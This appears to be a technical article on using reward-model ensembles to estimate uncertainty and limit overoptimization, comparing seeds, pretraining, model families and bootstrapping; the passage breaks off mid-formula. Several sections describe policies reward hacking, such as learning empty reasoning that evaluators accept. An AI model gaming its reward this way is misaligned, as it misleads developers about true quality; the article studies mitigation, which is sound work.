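# Reward-model ensembles as uncertainty estimates: random seeds, bootstrapped data, lightweight heads, LoRA adapters and dropout compared

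## What the spread of an ensemble is meant to measure

A reward model is a neural network that reads a prompt and a response and returns a single number, an estimate of how much people would like that response. Developers of language models train it on human judgements and then use its scores in place of further judgements, because it can score millions of responses, far more than a group of raters could. Some of those scores are wrong, and a single score doesn't show whether it is one of them. One way to find scores that may be wrong is to use a reward-model ensemble. The developer trains several reward models, or several variants of one that take less compute, scores the same response with all of them, and treats disagreement as a sign of possible error. The models or variants are the *members* of the ensemble, and the standard deviation (SD) or variance of their scores for one response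 is the *spread*.

How far to trust the spread depends on what it measures, and that goes back to how reward models get their scores.

### From comparisons to scores

Raters usually do not hand out numbers. They see two responses to the same prompt and say which they prefer, and training has to turn these choices into scores. Most reward models do this with the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods for reward models from ETH Zurich, gives the standard form. Each response y to a prompt x has a score r(x, y), and the probability that a rater prefers y to another response y′ is

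P(y preferred to y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

The difference inside the brackets is the *margin*. A margin of 0 means an even chance, a margin of 1 means 73%, and a margin of 3 means 95%. Training looks for the scores that make the raters' actual choices most probable. If y⁺ is the response that the rater preferred and y⁻ the other one, the loss for that comparison is

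−log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)),

averaged over the whole dataset. A margin of 2 in the right direction costs 0.13, and a margin of 2 in the wrong direction costs 2.13.

Statisticians have known for decades when a Bradley-Terry model can determine the strengths of players in a tournament, where each player has a separate strength and plays a number of games. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that this theory does not carry over directly to reward models, because one network has to score all prompts and responses. Most responses that a reward model will score appear in none of its training comparisons, so their scores are extrapolations.

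Developers use the scores in two main ways. In *best-of-n* sampling, they draw n responses from the language model (the *policy*) and keep the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, they train the policy itself to produce higher-scoring responses, usually with a penalty on how far it moves from its starting point. The common measure of that distance is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For best-of-n, this divergence is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 1.8 for n = 16 and 8.4 for n = 12,500.

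Both procedures search for high scores, so they also find responses that the reward model scores too high. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human labels were too expensive, they replaced the raters with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, the *gold* reward model, and trained smaller reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on its choices. As they optimized against a small model, the gold score first rose and then fell. For best-of-n it followed the curve d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence and α and β depend on the reward model. The curve peaks at d = α/(2β). Beyond the peak, the score under the reward model keeps rising while true quality falls, which is called *overoptimization* or reward hacking. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) use essentially the same definition in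 *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*.

Aouad and colleagues also asked how much optimization a given amount of data can support. With a gold model of 70 billion parameters and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion, they found that the gain over the starting policy grows roughly as the square root of either the KL divergence or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. Because of the logarithm, collecting more comparisons helps only slowly. Under their upper bound, ten times as many comparisons raise the useful KL divergence by at most about 2.3, which in best-of-n corresponds to a tenfold larger n.

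Gao and colleagues give a simple account of why selecting responses by score leads to errors, which is also the plainest argument for an ensemble. If a score is the true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed, the expected share of a high score that reflects quality is the variance of quality divided by the variance of quality plus noise. When the two variances are equal, a response that scores 2 points above average is expected to be 1 point better than average. If the score is instead the average of five members whose noise is independent, the noise variance drops to a fifth, and the expected quality of a response with the same score rises to about 1.67 points above average. But in this account true quality never falls as the score rises, and in the experiments it did. Gao and colleagues conclude that the noise must have a different distribution, or that there must be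 some other kind of error. Averaging does not obviously help in those cases, so users of ensembles turn from the mean of the members to their spread.

### Two reasons for doubt

The standard distinction is between *aleatoric* uncertainty, which comes from chance in the outcome itself, and *epistemic* uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge and which more information can in principle reduce. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) introduces it with two examples. Someone asked whether a tossed coin will land heads or tails will put the odds at even, and so will someone who knows no Swahili when asked whether "kichwa" means head or tail. Looking in a dictionary would remove the uncertainty about the word (it means head), but no amount of reading would remove the uncertainty about the coin.

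In preference data, the element of chance comes from the raters. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) state in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* that human annotators usually agree 60 to 75 percent of the time, and they flipped a quarter of the labels in some of their synthetic data to imitate this disagreement. The lack of knowledge comes from the limited size of the dataset, which covers only a small fraction of what people ask and what models answer.

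A single reward model's output can't show whether raters disagree or the model lacks relevant training data, because it can be the same in both cases. Suppose the model scores two responses 2.1 and 2.2. The margin of 0.1 gives the second response about a 52% predicted probability of being preferred. Raters may be split on this pair, and would still be split if a thousand of them were asked. Or the training data may have contained nothing like these responses, and a slightly different training run would have produced a margin of 3. A score for only one response is even less informative, because it isn't a probability.

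Hüllermeier and Waegeman note that this distinction may not be useful to an agent that must decide at once, but is useful to one that can decline to decide or gather more data. A developer can do both, by discounting a doubtful score during optimization or by sending the pair to raters, though the second won't help if raters are simply split.

Reading an ensemble's spread as epistemic uncertainty depends on an assumption in the Bradley-Terry model, which *RewardUQ* states explicitly. The model treats the true score as fixed and the rater's choice as a weighted coin flip, so any uncertainty about the score must be epistemic. Some designs drop this assumption and train a reward model to predict both a mean and a variance for each reward. The predicted variance represents noise in the reward itself, so it is aleatoric and distinct from disagreement between ensemble members.

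Researchers do not agree on how to define epistemic uncertainty. Suppose that two models remain plausible, one certain that raters prefer response A and the other certain that they prefer B. *Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, uses a similar case to show that definitions conflict. Epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if it is measured by how much the models disagree, but close to zero if it is measured by how many models remain plausible, since only two do. Other researchers define it by how well the training data support the prediction. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) finds the division between the two kinds of uncertainty contradictory and proposes a replacement. An ensemble's spread follows the disagreement definition, so readers who have another definition in mind will expect it to measure something it does not.

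### The mean, the spread and the rules that combine them

With K members and scores r₁ to r_K for the same response, the ensemble's score and spread are usually

mean = (r₁ + … + r_K) / K

spread = √( Σ (r_k − mean)² / (K − 1) ).

Optimization needs one number per response, so the developer has to choose a rule that combines the members' scores. The common ones are the mean, the median, the minimum, and the mean minus a penalty on the spread. Here is how they come out for three members and two responses to the same prompt:

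| | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Mean | Median | Minimum | Spread (SD) | Mean − SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 0.10 | 2.00 |
| Response B | 3.5 | 0.4 | 2.7 | 2.2 | 2.7 | 0.4 | 1.61 | 0.59 |

B wins narrowly on the mean and clearly on the median, but A wins on both the minimum and the mean minus one SD. The table doesn't show whether member 2's score for B reflects a flaw in B or an error in member 2.

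Coste and colleagues argue that the mean offers no protection against a single member that overrates a response, because its error still raises the average. The minimum avoids this problem as long as at least one member does not overrate the response, and it has no setting to tune, but it can score good responses so low that they lose. The penalty is a compromise between the two. Their version subtracts λ times the variance, not the SD, with λ = 0.5 in their main best-of-n results. In the example above, any λ larger than about 0.06 puts A ahead.

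Early evidence on the choice of rule is mixed. Coste and colleagues trained reward models of 44 million parameters on data with a quarter of the labels flipped. Best-of-n selection overoptimized the mean score, but not the minimum or the variance-penalized score. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) used human preference labels and members of 220 million to 3 billion parameters. It found only small differences between most rules, with the mean usually at or near the top and the minimum worse than the others. Both studies used models that are tiny by present standards.

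The same three members also show how an ensemble can separate the two kinds of uncertainty. Their margins for B over A are 1.5, −1.8 and 0.6, so their probabilities that a rater prefers B are 82%, 14% and 65%, on average about 53.5%. Code the rater's choice as 1 or 0, and its total variance at 53.5% is 0.249. This splits exactly into two parts. The average variance within each member's own prediction is 0.167, the aleatoric part, and the variance between the members' predictions is 0.082, the epistemic part. Three members that all predicted 53.5% would give the same average and the same total, with nothing in the epistemic part. (The split into within and between is the standard one, and *RewardUQ* gives it along with a similar one for entropy. Whole families of metrics then test whether the resulting probabilities and their bounds match how often raters really choose each response.)

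### The constant that comparisons leave free

Comparing scores across members assumes that a score of 2.0 means the same thing for each of them, which the training loss does not guarantee. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt, so adding a constant C(x) to every score a model gives for prompt x changes neither the preference probabilities nor the loss. As Eisenstein and colleagues point out, each member can therefore settle on a different constant for each prompt, which makes the median and the minimum across members meaningless.

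Adding a constant to both of one member's scores leaves every member's ranking of the two responses unchanged, but it can change the spread a great deal. In the example, if member 1's scores both rise by 5, the spread of A goes from 0.10 to 2.80 and that of B from 1.61 to 4.17. If member 2's scores rise by 5 instead, the scores for A become 2.0, 7.2 and 2.1, and those for B 3.5, 5.4 and 2.7. A then has the larger spread, 2.97 against 1.39. The minimum now favours B, 2.7 to 2.0, and so does the mean minus one SD, 2.48 to 0.79, whereas both of these cautious rules favoured A before the shift. Only the mean still favours the same response, because it rises by the same amount for both.

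The usual remedy is to add a small penalty to each member's loss:

η · (r(x, y⁺) + r(x, y⁻))².

Adding a constant C(x) to both scores leaves the margin unchanged but moves their sum by 2C(x), so a penalty on that sum pulls each pair towards a midpoint of zero and gives the members a common origin. Eisenstein and colleagues introduced this penalty for their ensembles, and *RewardUQ* calls it crucial and often overlooked. Its experiments used a weight of 0.01 for one design and searched over 0, 0.01 and 0.1 for another, and for some base models the selected weight was 0. Gao and colleagues had recentred their models more simply, by setting each one's average score on the initial policy's responses to zero. This removes one overall constant per model but leaves the part that varies from prompt to prompt. Reward models that learn from ratings of single responses, such as labels for whether a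 summary is factual, do not have this problem.

The penalty fixes the origin by convention, and this choice affects the spread of each response's scores. If the penalty centred this pair exactly, each member would give A half its margin and B the negative of that. A's scores would be −0.75, 0.9 and −0.3, and B's would be 0.75, −0.9 and 0.3. Both responses would then have the same spread, 0.85, and the mean minus one SD would favour B again. Real training does not centre each pair exactly, since the penalty's weight is small and the network has to fit many pairs at once. Still, the spread of a single response is partly an artefact of where the zero lies, which comparisons alone do not determine.

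Measuring the spread of the margins is cleaner. The margins are 1.5, −1.8 and 0.6, and their SD of 1.71 stays the same if a constant is added to all of one member's scores. A margin needs two responses, though. Pairs being chosen for labeling already have two, but reinforcement learning often scores one response at a time, so the developer would have to supply a reference response for comparison.

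### What differs between members

A common origin makes disagreement between members comparable but not necessarily informative, because members can only disagree about what their training allowed to vary. Hüllermeier and Waegeman distinguish two kinds of epistemic uncertainty, one about whether training has found the best model of a given type and the other about whether that type is right. Disagreement between members that share one architecture reflects the first kind, and if the architecture is at fault, they may all be wrong together.

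Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, gives an example with two places, where all the training data come from the first. A hidden fair coin fixes every label at the second and has no influence on the labels in the data. The uncertainty about the second place is a lack of knowledge, because a single observation there would remove it, but it stays at one bit however much data one collects at the first. Reinforcement learning can put a reward model in a similar position when it moves the policy towards responses unlike any that raters have compared.

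Young then proves that in such cases disagreement can fail to track the uncertainty it is meant to measure. In one idealized training regime, the members all converge on the same prediction, so the spread falls to zero while the real uncertainty is unchanged. In another, where the members fit a fixed dataset exactly, the spread is noise left over from their random starting weights, and a training setting controls its scale. These theorems about simplified learners do not show how strong either effect is in a large reward model, but they do mean that a small spread is weak evidence of safety until one knows what produced it.

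So the designs have to be told apart by the source of their disagreement. A reward model has a *backbone*, the pretrained language model that turns a prompt and response into a list of numbers called an embedding, and a *head*, the small final part that turns the embedding into a score. Designs differ in how much of this each member has to itself. (One relative, the Laplace approximation, has no separate members. It fits a Gaussian distribution around the trained parameters and computes a spread from that.)

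| Design | What differs between members | What members share |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning ensemble | Random seed of fine-tuning: starting weights of the head, order of the data | Pretrained starting weights and the comparisons |
| Pretraining ensemble | Random seed of pretraining: starting weights of the backbone, sample of pretraining text | Architecture and the comparisons |
| Bootstrapped ensemble | Each member's own resample or reweighting of the comparisons | Usually the pretrained starting weights |
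| Linear or MLP heads (an MLP is a small neural network) | Weights of the head | The backbone, and so the embedding |
| LoRA adapters (small trainable additions to frozen weights) | Weights of the adapter, usually with a head of its own | The frozen backbone |
| Monte Carlo dropout | Which units are switched off at random on each scoring pass | All trained weights |

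## Full copies that differ in fine-tuning or pretraining seed

The most direct design is the fine-tuning ensemble, in which the developer trains the whole reward model several times on all of the comparisons, changing only the random seed. It needs no new architecture and no decision about how to divide the data, and each member can be used on its own as an ordinary reward model. However, changing only the seed may not make the members differ enough to give a useful estimate of uncertainty.

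### From a different seed to a different function

According to Coste and colleagues, the seed of a fine-tuning run sets the reward head's starting weights and the order of the comparisons. The head starts with random weights because the pretrained model has no reward head. Both differences seem small compared with the backbone, whose millions or billions of weights start out identical in every member.

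Full fine-tuning makes these small differences grow. Suppose the head is linear, so that the score is the product w · h(x, y) of a weight vector w and the embedding h(x, y). For a comparison with margin m, the gradient of the loss with respect to the preferred response's embedding is

−(1 − σ(m)) · w.

Training therefore pushes the chosen response's embedding along w and the rejected response's embedding the opposite way. Since each member starts with a different random w, the first batch pushes their identical backbones in different directions, and every later batch acts on backbones that already differ. Each member's loss depends only on its own scores, so it has no term that makes the members more alike. With a frozen backbone, training would learn only w, which is a convex problem where the starting point matters far less.

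Members can differ substantially and still fit the data equally well, because many scoring functions are compatible with a limited set of comparisons. Eisenstein and colleagues treat this as a case of *underspecification*, in which models from the same training procedure perform alike on held-out data from the training distribution but differently on other data. This makes a single reward model less dependable, but an ensemble relies on it to estimate uncertainty. The hope is that members agree where the comparisons settle the answer and disagree where they don't.

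Underspecification is also a reason to keep all the members of an ensemble, because the one with the lowest validation loss may not be robust. Among the five 44-million-parameter models that Coste and colleagues trained on clean labels, the model with the highest validation loss did not overoptimize under best-of-n, while others with lower losses did.

### Five fine-tuned copies against one

Most of the evidence for this design comes from that 2023 study, in which Coste and colleagues rebuilt the gold-model experiment of Gao and colleagues from openly available components. The policy was a 1.4-billion-parameter model from Pythia, a family of small open language models, and the gold model was a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on human preferences. The policy answered each of 46,000 prompts twice, and the gold model labeled the better answer. One version of the data kept these labels,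 and a noisy version flipped a quarter of them. Coste and colleagues trained reward models of 7 million, 44 million and 1.3 billion parameters, with five members per ensemble. They trained every member on all the data, because training on less gives a higher validation loss and a worse model.

They argue for several copies partly because this takes less compute than training a larger reward model. A larger one also overoptimizes less, but someone must first pretrain a larger model for it to start from, whereas an ensemble multiplies only the fine-tuning. Combining the two helped further in their experiments. Even when each reward model had 1.3 billion parameters, almost as many as the policy, an ensemble of five did better than a single one.

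The best-of-n experiments went up to n = 12,500, where all the ensemble rules improved the gold score over the average single model, by up to about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. (The abstract gives the maximum as 70%.) These percentages deserve little weight because they depend on the gold model's arbitrary zero point. The comparison is also made at an extreme n, where single models trained on noisy labels are already past their peak gold score.

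The same study's win rates are easier to interpret. With noisy labels and 44-million-parameter members, the ensemble's chosen response had a higher gold score than a single model's on about 58% of prompts, whichever rule combined the members. With 1.3-billion-parameter members, the win rate was 72% for the mean and 74% for the mean minus a variance penalty. The advantage is real and was larger for the larger models, but "75% better" makes the small-model result sound more dramatic than it was.

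The reinforcement learning experiments used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm for training language models on a reward. With noisy labels, a single 44-million-parameter reward model needed a KL penalty of 0.2 to stop overoptimization, which greatly reduced performance. With an ensemble of five, combined by the minimum or the variance penalty, a KL penalty of 0.01 was enough and did not noticeably reduce performance. Without any KL penalty, these two rules reduced overoptimization but did not stop it.

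The choice of rule mattered more in PPO than in best-of-n. PPO against the mean of five 7-million-parameter reward models produced a policy that won 51% of comparisons with policies trained on a single reward model. The minimum and the variance penalty reached 58% and 59%. With 1.3-billion-parameter reward models, the mean reached 56% and the variance penalty 63%. These results are some of the better evidence that the spread of a fine-tuning ensemble carries information, since the variance penalty differs from the mean only in using the spread.

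Final performance improved noticeably when the ensemble grew from three members to four, but in most cases it barely changed from four to five.

### What correlated errors cost

Diminishing returns are what one should expect if the members' errors overlap. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work this out with a formula that survey statisticians have long used for correlated samples. Suppose each of K members makes errors with variance s², and the errors of any two members have an average correlation ρ. Then

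variance of the mean's error = s² · (1 + (K − 1)ρ) / K

expected variance of the members around their mean = s² · (1 − ρ)(K − 1) / K.

(The second line divides by K, not K − 1, and assumes that the members share an origin.)

The two quantities always add up to s². The first is the error that remains after averaging, and the second is the disagreement the developer can see. With five members and ρ = 0, 20% of the variance remains as error and 80% appears as disagreement. The split is 60% to 40% at ρ = 0.5 and 92% to 8% at ρ = 0.9. Higher correlation therefore leaves more error in the mean and makes the spread a weaker warning of that error.

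The formula also implies a limit on how much extra members can help. K correlated members reduce the error as much as K / (1 + (K − 1)ρ) independent ones would, and this number stays below 1/ρ however large K gets. At ρ = 0.5, five members are equivalent to 1.7 independent ones and a thousand to just under 2. Coste and colleagues did not report error correlations, but a plateau at four or five members is consistent with this limit.

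The developer also cannot determine ρ from the scores alone. Afrin and Shihab prove that adding any quantity to the true quality of the responses and subtracting it from every member's error leaves all the scores unchanged. An ensemble with a large shared error can therefore produce the same scores as one with no shared error. To tell them apart, the developer needs outside evidence, such as human labels or checkable answers, or an assumption about how the errors arise.

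Members of a fine-tuning ensemble have two obvious sources of shared error: the comparisons they are trained on and the pretrained weights they start from. In 2022, Adam Gleave and Geoffrey Irving suspected that the shared pretrained weights were to blame when an ensemble performed worse than they had hoped. Pretraining the members separately as well would test this suspicion.

### Five pretrainings, each fine-tuned five times

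In a 2023 paper, revised in 2024, Eisenstein and colleagues at Google pretrained the company's T5 text model five times from scratch at each of three sizes: base (220 million parameters), large (770 million) and XL (3 billion). No run got through the whole corpus, so the models from different seeds were also trained on different samples of web text. They fine-tuned each of the five models with five more seeds, which gave 25 reward models per size and task. From these they could assemble fine-tuning ensembles (one pretraining, five fine-tunings) and pretraining ensembles (five pretrainings, one fine-tuning of each).

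Two of the three tasks use human preferences, between summaries of Reddit posts in TL;DR and between an assistant's replies in Helpfulness. In the third, XSum/NLI, the reward models learn from individually labeled examples, rather than comparisons, whether one text follows from another. They then judge whether a news summary is faithful to the article.

The 25 models performed almost identically on held-out data similar to their training data. XL models averaged 71.4% accuracy on TL;DR with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, and 69.2% on Helpfulness with a standard deviation of 0.6. Differences between seeds became clear only under optimization. When one XL model picked the best of 64 TL;DR summaries, the average score it gave rose from 0.67 to 2.88. Models with the same pretraining seed but a different fine-tuning seed gave those summaries an average of 2.63, and models with a different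 pretraining seed gave them 2.35. The apparent gain of 2.21 points therefore shrank to about 89% of its size under the first group and about 76% under the second. Changing only the fine-tuning seed revealed less than half of the overestimate that changing both seeds revealed. Neither percentage accounts for errors shared by all 25 models.

Models also disagreed about which of 16 summaries was best. Two base models with the same pretraining picked the same summary 70% of the time, compared with 45% for two with different pretraining. For XL models, the figures were 57% and 40%. The gap in agreement therefore shrank with size from 25 to 17 points, and on Helpfulness it shrank from 21 to 11, mainly because larger models with the same pretraining agreed less. Fine-tuning seeds alone may produce more diversity as models grow, but three sizes up to 3 billion parameters aren't enough to establish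 that, and the gap in scores, which Eisenstein and colleagues emphasize, did not disappear with size.

The next table shows the percentage of prompts on which the response selected by best-of-n beat one from the starting policy, with n = 64 for TL;DR and 32 for Helpfulness. A larger T5 reward model, T5-XXL, was the judge. The ensembles scored each response by the mean of their members' rewards.

| Task and size of members | Single model | Fine-tuning ensemble | Pretraining ensemble |
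|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, 220 million | 68.5 | 70.0 | 72.1 |
| TL;DR, 770 million | 79.2 | 81.4 | 85.0 |
| TL;DR, 3 billion | 85.3 | 87.3 | 90.0 |
| Helpfulness, 220 million | 72.7 | 74.1 | 75.2 |
| Helpfulness, 770 million | 75.9 | 77.6 | 79.2 |
| Helpfulness, 3 billion | 77.9 | 80.5 | 81.6 |

The methods rank in the same order in every row, but most of the gaps between one method and the next are only one to three points. On TL;DR, going from a fine-tuning ensemble to a pretraining ensemble helped more than going from a single model to a fine-tuning ensemble. For the largest models on Helpfulness, the reverse was true. Model size mattered more than either kind of seed. On TL;DR, five separately pretrained 770-million-parameter models did about as well as one 3-billion-parameter model, and five fine-tunings of the same 770-million-parameter model did worse.

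Separate pretraining produced these gains by making the members' average more accurate, so they are little evidence of whether the spread between members is useful. Using the spread did not help here, since subtracting one standard deviation from the mean lowered the best TL;DR figure slightly, from 90.0% to 89.5%.

The designs differed more under reinforcement learning, because it moves the policy further from its starting point. The next table shows the average score T5-XXL gave to Helpfulness policies trained against 220-million-parameter reward models. The ensembles again used the mean.

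| KL penalty | Single model | Fine-tuning ensemble | Pretraining ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

With a strong penalty, the single model, the fine-tuning ensemble and the pretraining ensemble perform almost equally. As the penalty weakens, the single model fails first, then the fine-tuning ensemble, and the pretraining ensemble declines last. With 3-billion-parameter reward models, the policies did not collapse in this way. At the weakest penalty, 0.01, the single model scored 2.25, the fine-tuning ensemble 2.56 and the pretraining ensemble 2.65, so the fine-tuning ensemble already provided most of the benefit.

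On XSum/NLI, pretraining and fine-tuning ensembles hardly differed, and both improved only a little on a single model. Eisenstein and colleagues suspect that factuality is too easy to satisfy, since every reward model, regardless of its pretraining, gives high scores to very short summaries. Across the three tasks, they also documented five reward hacks that pretraining ensembles did not stop.

### Why the two studies reach different conclusions

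Coste and colleagues concluded that conservative ensembles practically eliminate overoptimization, while Eisenstein and colleagues concluded that ensembles only reduce it. Their results conflict less than their conclusions, because both studies found that several fine-tuned copies beat one, and Coste and colleagues never tried separate pretraining. The studies still disagree about how much error remains, and several differences in their methods are relevant to that.

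The source of the labels probably matters most. When a gold model both labels the data and judges the outcome, anything it rewards is correct by definition, including quirks that a person would object to. Coste and colleagues also added noise by flipping labels at random, regardless of what the responses contained, so the flips taught no member a consistent false preference. Human labels can teach one. Raters of the TL;DR summaries chose slightly longer ones on average, for instance, and every member trained on their choices could learn to reward length. Members with different seeds are fairly likely to respond differently to random flips, but much less likely to disagree about a regularity that runs through the whole dataset.

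The two studies also evaluated responses differently. Eisenstein and colleagues used T5-XXL, which was trained on the same preference data as the reward models it evaluated and so could share their mistakes. They therefore also prompted PaLM 2, a general language model, to compare responses from the XL experiments. For best-of-n, these comparisons confirmed that single models were worse than ensembles on both tasks, and showed a significant advantage for pretraining ensembles on TL;DR but not on Helpfulness. In reinforcement learning, they revealed more reward hacking than T5-XXL had. Coste and colleagues used a gold model that also supplied the preference labels, so its scores were correct by definition within that experiment, but they could not show whether people would have liked the results. Neither study relied on human judges for its final comparisons.

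Eisenstein and colleagues also point out that the two groups measured the trade-off between reward and KL divergence differently. Coste and colleagues recorded both quantities during a single run, so at any given divergence the policy may not yet have reached the reward it could have achieved. Eisenstein and colleagues trained a separate policy for each KL penalty, for a fixed 20,000 steps that they expected to bring it roughly to convergence. Coste and colleagues used 3,000 steps in their main runs. They extended one experiment to 10,000 steps and saw no late collapse, so short training is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

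For developers who work with human preferences, the more cautious conclusion is the better guide because it comes from data with the kind of error they will encounter. Both studies used reward models of at most 3 billion parameters, so we can't tell from them how much copies of a much larger model would diverge across seeds.

### Borrowing diversity from other model families

Few developers can pretrain a modern language model five times to get an ensemble. Eisenstein and colleagues released their 15 T5 checkpoints, but those models are small and use an old design. A cheaper option is to start each member from a different company's open model, such as Llama, Gemma, Qwen or Mistral. These families differ in architecture, training text and later tuning as well as in seed, so they would probably disagree more than models that differ only in seed. Work from 2025 and 2026 is relevant to this idea,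 but none of it repeats the five-by-five experiment with model families in place of seeds.

It is fairly well established that the base model's family has a lasting effect on a reward model. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, examined ten leading open reward models, some built on Llama and some on Gemma. They had each model score possible one-word answers to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is, then ranked the answers by score. Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", higher than Gemma-based models did, while Gemma-based models ranked words about relationships, such as "love", higher.

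To isolate the cause, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B with the same comparisons and settings. On a dataset of about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two narrowed only during the first third of training. On another dataset, it took roughly 100,000 comparisons to mitigate the difference, and a gap still remained between Qwen and each of the other two families. They trained LoRA adapters, which may preserve more of the base model than training full copies would. They also kept the seeds fixed, so their runs don't show how far a new seed alone would move the rankings.

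The finding supports mixing model families, because they differ in a way that training on identical preference data does not quickly erase. But neither "freedom" nor "love" is a wrong answer to the question, so some of the spread in a mixed ensemble will reflect differences like this one rather than errors. Penalizing the spread would steer the policy away from responses that the families score differently, even when none of the scores is mistaken.

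Reward models from different developers can use different scales and zero points, and the model with the widest scale would dominate a spread computed from raw scores. Afrin and Shihab therefore subtract each model's average score and divide by a scale factor, estimating both on separate data. This does not remove offsets that vary from prompt to prompt.

Their own measurements suggest that mixing families adds less independence than the number of members implies. One panel had four ready-made reward models from three families: two DeBERTa models (an older and smaller kind of language model), one Gemma and one Mistral. Its error variance was equal to that of about 1.5 independent models. By the formula above, this corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.56, at which a panel of any size would be equivalent to at most 1.8 independent models. The true figure may be somewhat better,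 because Afrin and Shihab measured errors against a Llama-based reward model, and any mistake by that model counts as an error shared by all four members. Pairs of DeBERTa models were equivalent to only 1.1 to 1.2 independent ones, but the researchers had no mixed pairs to compare them with and say that they can't draw a conclusion from their data about how same-family and cross-family ensembles compare.

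In a second experiment, Afrin and Shihab tested every combination of five such reward models on selecting the best of 32 answers to grade-school maths problems, where correctness can be checked. Using all five instead of one raised the share of correct selections by 2.8 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). None of the more elaborate ways of combining scores, including taking the minimum and penalising uncertainty, was distinguishable from the plain mean. The model that wrote the answers got only 3% of them right, which limited the experiment's ability to detect differences.

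Reinforcement learning is the harder test, and a mixed panel of evaluators has failed it at least once. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on maths problems without using the correct answers. The reward was the log-probability that an evaluator model answered "Yes" when asked whether the solution was correct. When the Qwen3 model evaluated itself, accuracy rose and later collapsed while the reward kept climbing. Averaging rewards from four model families (Qwen3, Llama 3.2, SmolLM3 and Mistral-Nemo) smoothed the reward curve, but accuracy still collapsed late in training. The policy had learned empty patterns of reasoning that most of the evaluators accepted.

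The four evaluators were prompted language models that had not been trained on preferences, so the result applies to reward models only by analogy. Rentschler and Roberts also used only the average. Even if most evaluators accepted the empty reasoning, some may have rejected it, and taking the minimum or penalizing the spread might have detected that disagreement. In their experiments, showing the evaluators the correct answer on just 1% of the prompts prevented most of the collapse.

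Changing the model family cannot remove errors that come from the training comparisons. *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (2025) studies prefix bias, a shift in a reward model's preferences caused by small changes to the opening words of its input. The researchers trained seven open models of different designs and sizes on the same comparisons, and all seven were susceptible. They suggest that the bias may come from the dataset rather than the pretrained models. In an ensemble of these seven, every member would have the bias, much as the members of the T5 ensembles shared reward hacks.

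Mixing model families also has practical drawbacks that varying only the seed avoids. Members from different families are rarely equally good. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) found that replacing the popular Llama 3 models with the best alternative of similar size improved reward models by 3% to 14%, so the choice of family can matter more than anything an ensemble adds in the experiments above. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) scored two reward models of the same series at 84.1 when built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama and 78.4 when built on a Qwen of equal size. When members differ this much in quality, some of their disagreement arises only because one is weaker. *A Systematic Analysis* also found that in December 2024, half of the top 30 entries on RewardBench, a widely used test of reward models, were built on Llama 3 models.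 A developer who downloads the top five may therefore get several from the same family.

Malik and colleagues found that reinforcement learning results can become significantly worse when the reward model doesn't come from the same lineage as the policy, even if the reward model does well on the benchmark. Most members of a mixed ensemble come from a different lineage by design, and it is unknown whether averaging them with a member of the right lineage repairs the damage. Malik and colleagues also found that reward models trained from different post-trained versions of a model had different abilities, even within one family. Starting ensemble members from several such versions may be a useful compromise between changing the seed and changing the family.

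Another option is to use the borrowed models only to measure the spread of scores. *GARDO* (2025), a method for training image generators, optimizes the policy against one reward model and estimates the score's uncertainty with an ensemble of ready-made reward models. It then applies its KL penalty selectively instead of to every image. In its experiments, the selective penalty limited reward hacking, and training progressed as fast as with no penalty. The lineage and average quality of the extra models should matter less here because the policy never trains directly on their scores, but this is a conjecture for language models, since *GARDO*'s experiments were on images.

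## Giving each member a different sample of the data

Members that differ in seed or model family still train on the same comparisons, so any accident in those comparisons affects all of them. The *bootstrap*, which the statistician Bradley Efron introduced in 1979, varies the comparisons instead. Ideally, a researcher who wanted to know how much an estimate depends on the data behind it would collect many new datasets and refit the model to each. That is rarely affordable, so the bootstrap uses the existing dataset as a stand-in for the population. From N comparisons, the developer draws N at random with replacement, so that some appear twice or more and others not at all, and trains a member on the result. Each further member gets a new draw. The spread then estimates how far the fitted scores would have moved had the developer happened to collect other comparisons. (Machine-learning researchers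 also use the name *bagging*, short for bootstrap aggregating.)

### Ten comparisons of one pair

Suppose raters compare responses A and B ten times and A wins seven. A reward model trained only on these comparisons will converge to the margin that makes this result most probable, the log-odds ln(7/3) = 0.85. The loss has a single minimum, so members that differ only in seed all reach this margin, regardless of initialization or data order, and their spread is zero. Yet if raters were evenly split, A would still win at least seven of ten comparisons about 17% of the time, so the data don't establish which response people prefer.

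Bootstrapped members disagree. One whose resample contains eight wins for A settles on 1.39, and one with five wins settles on 0. For n comparisons and a winning share p, the standard deviation of these margins is approximately

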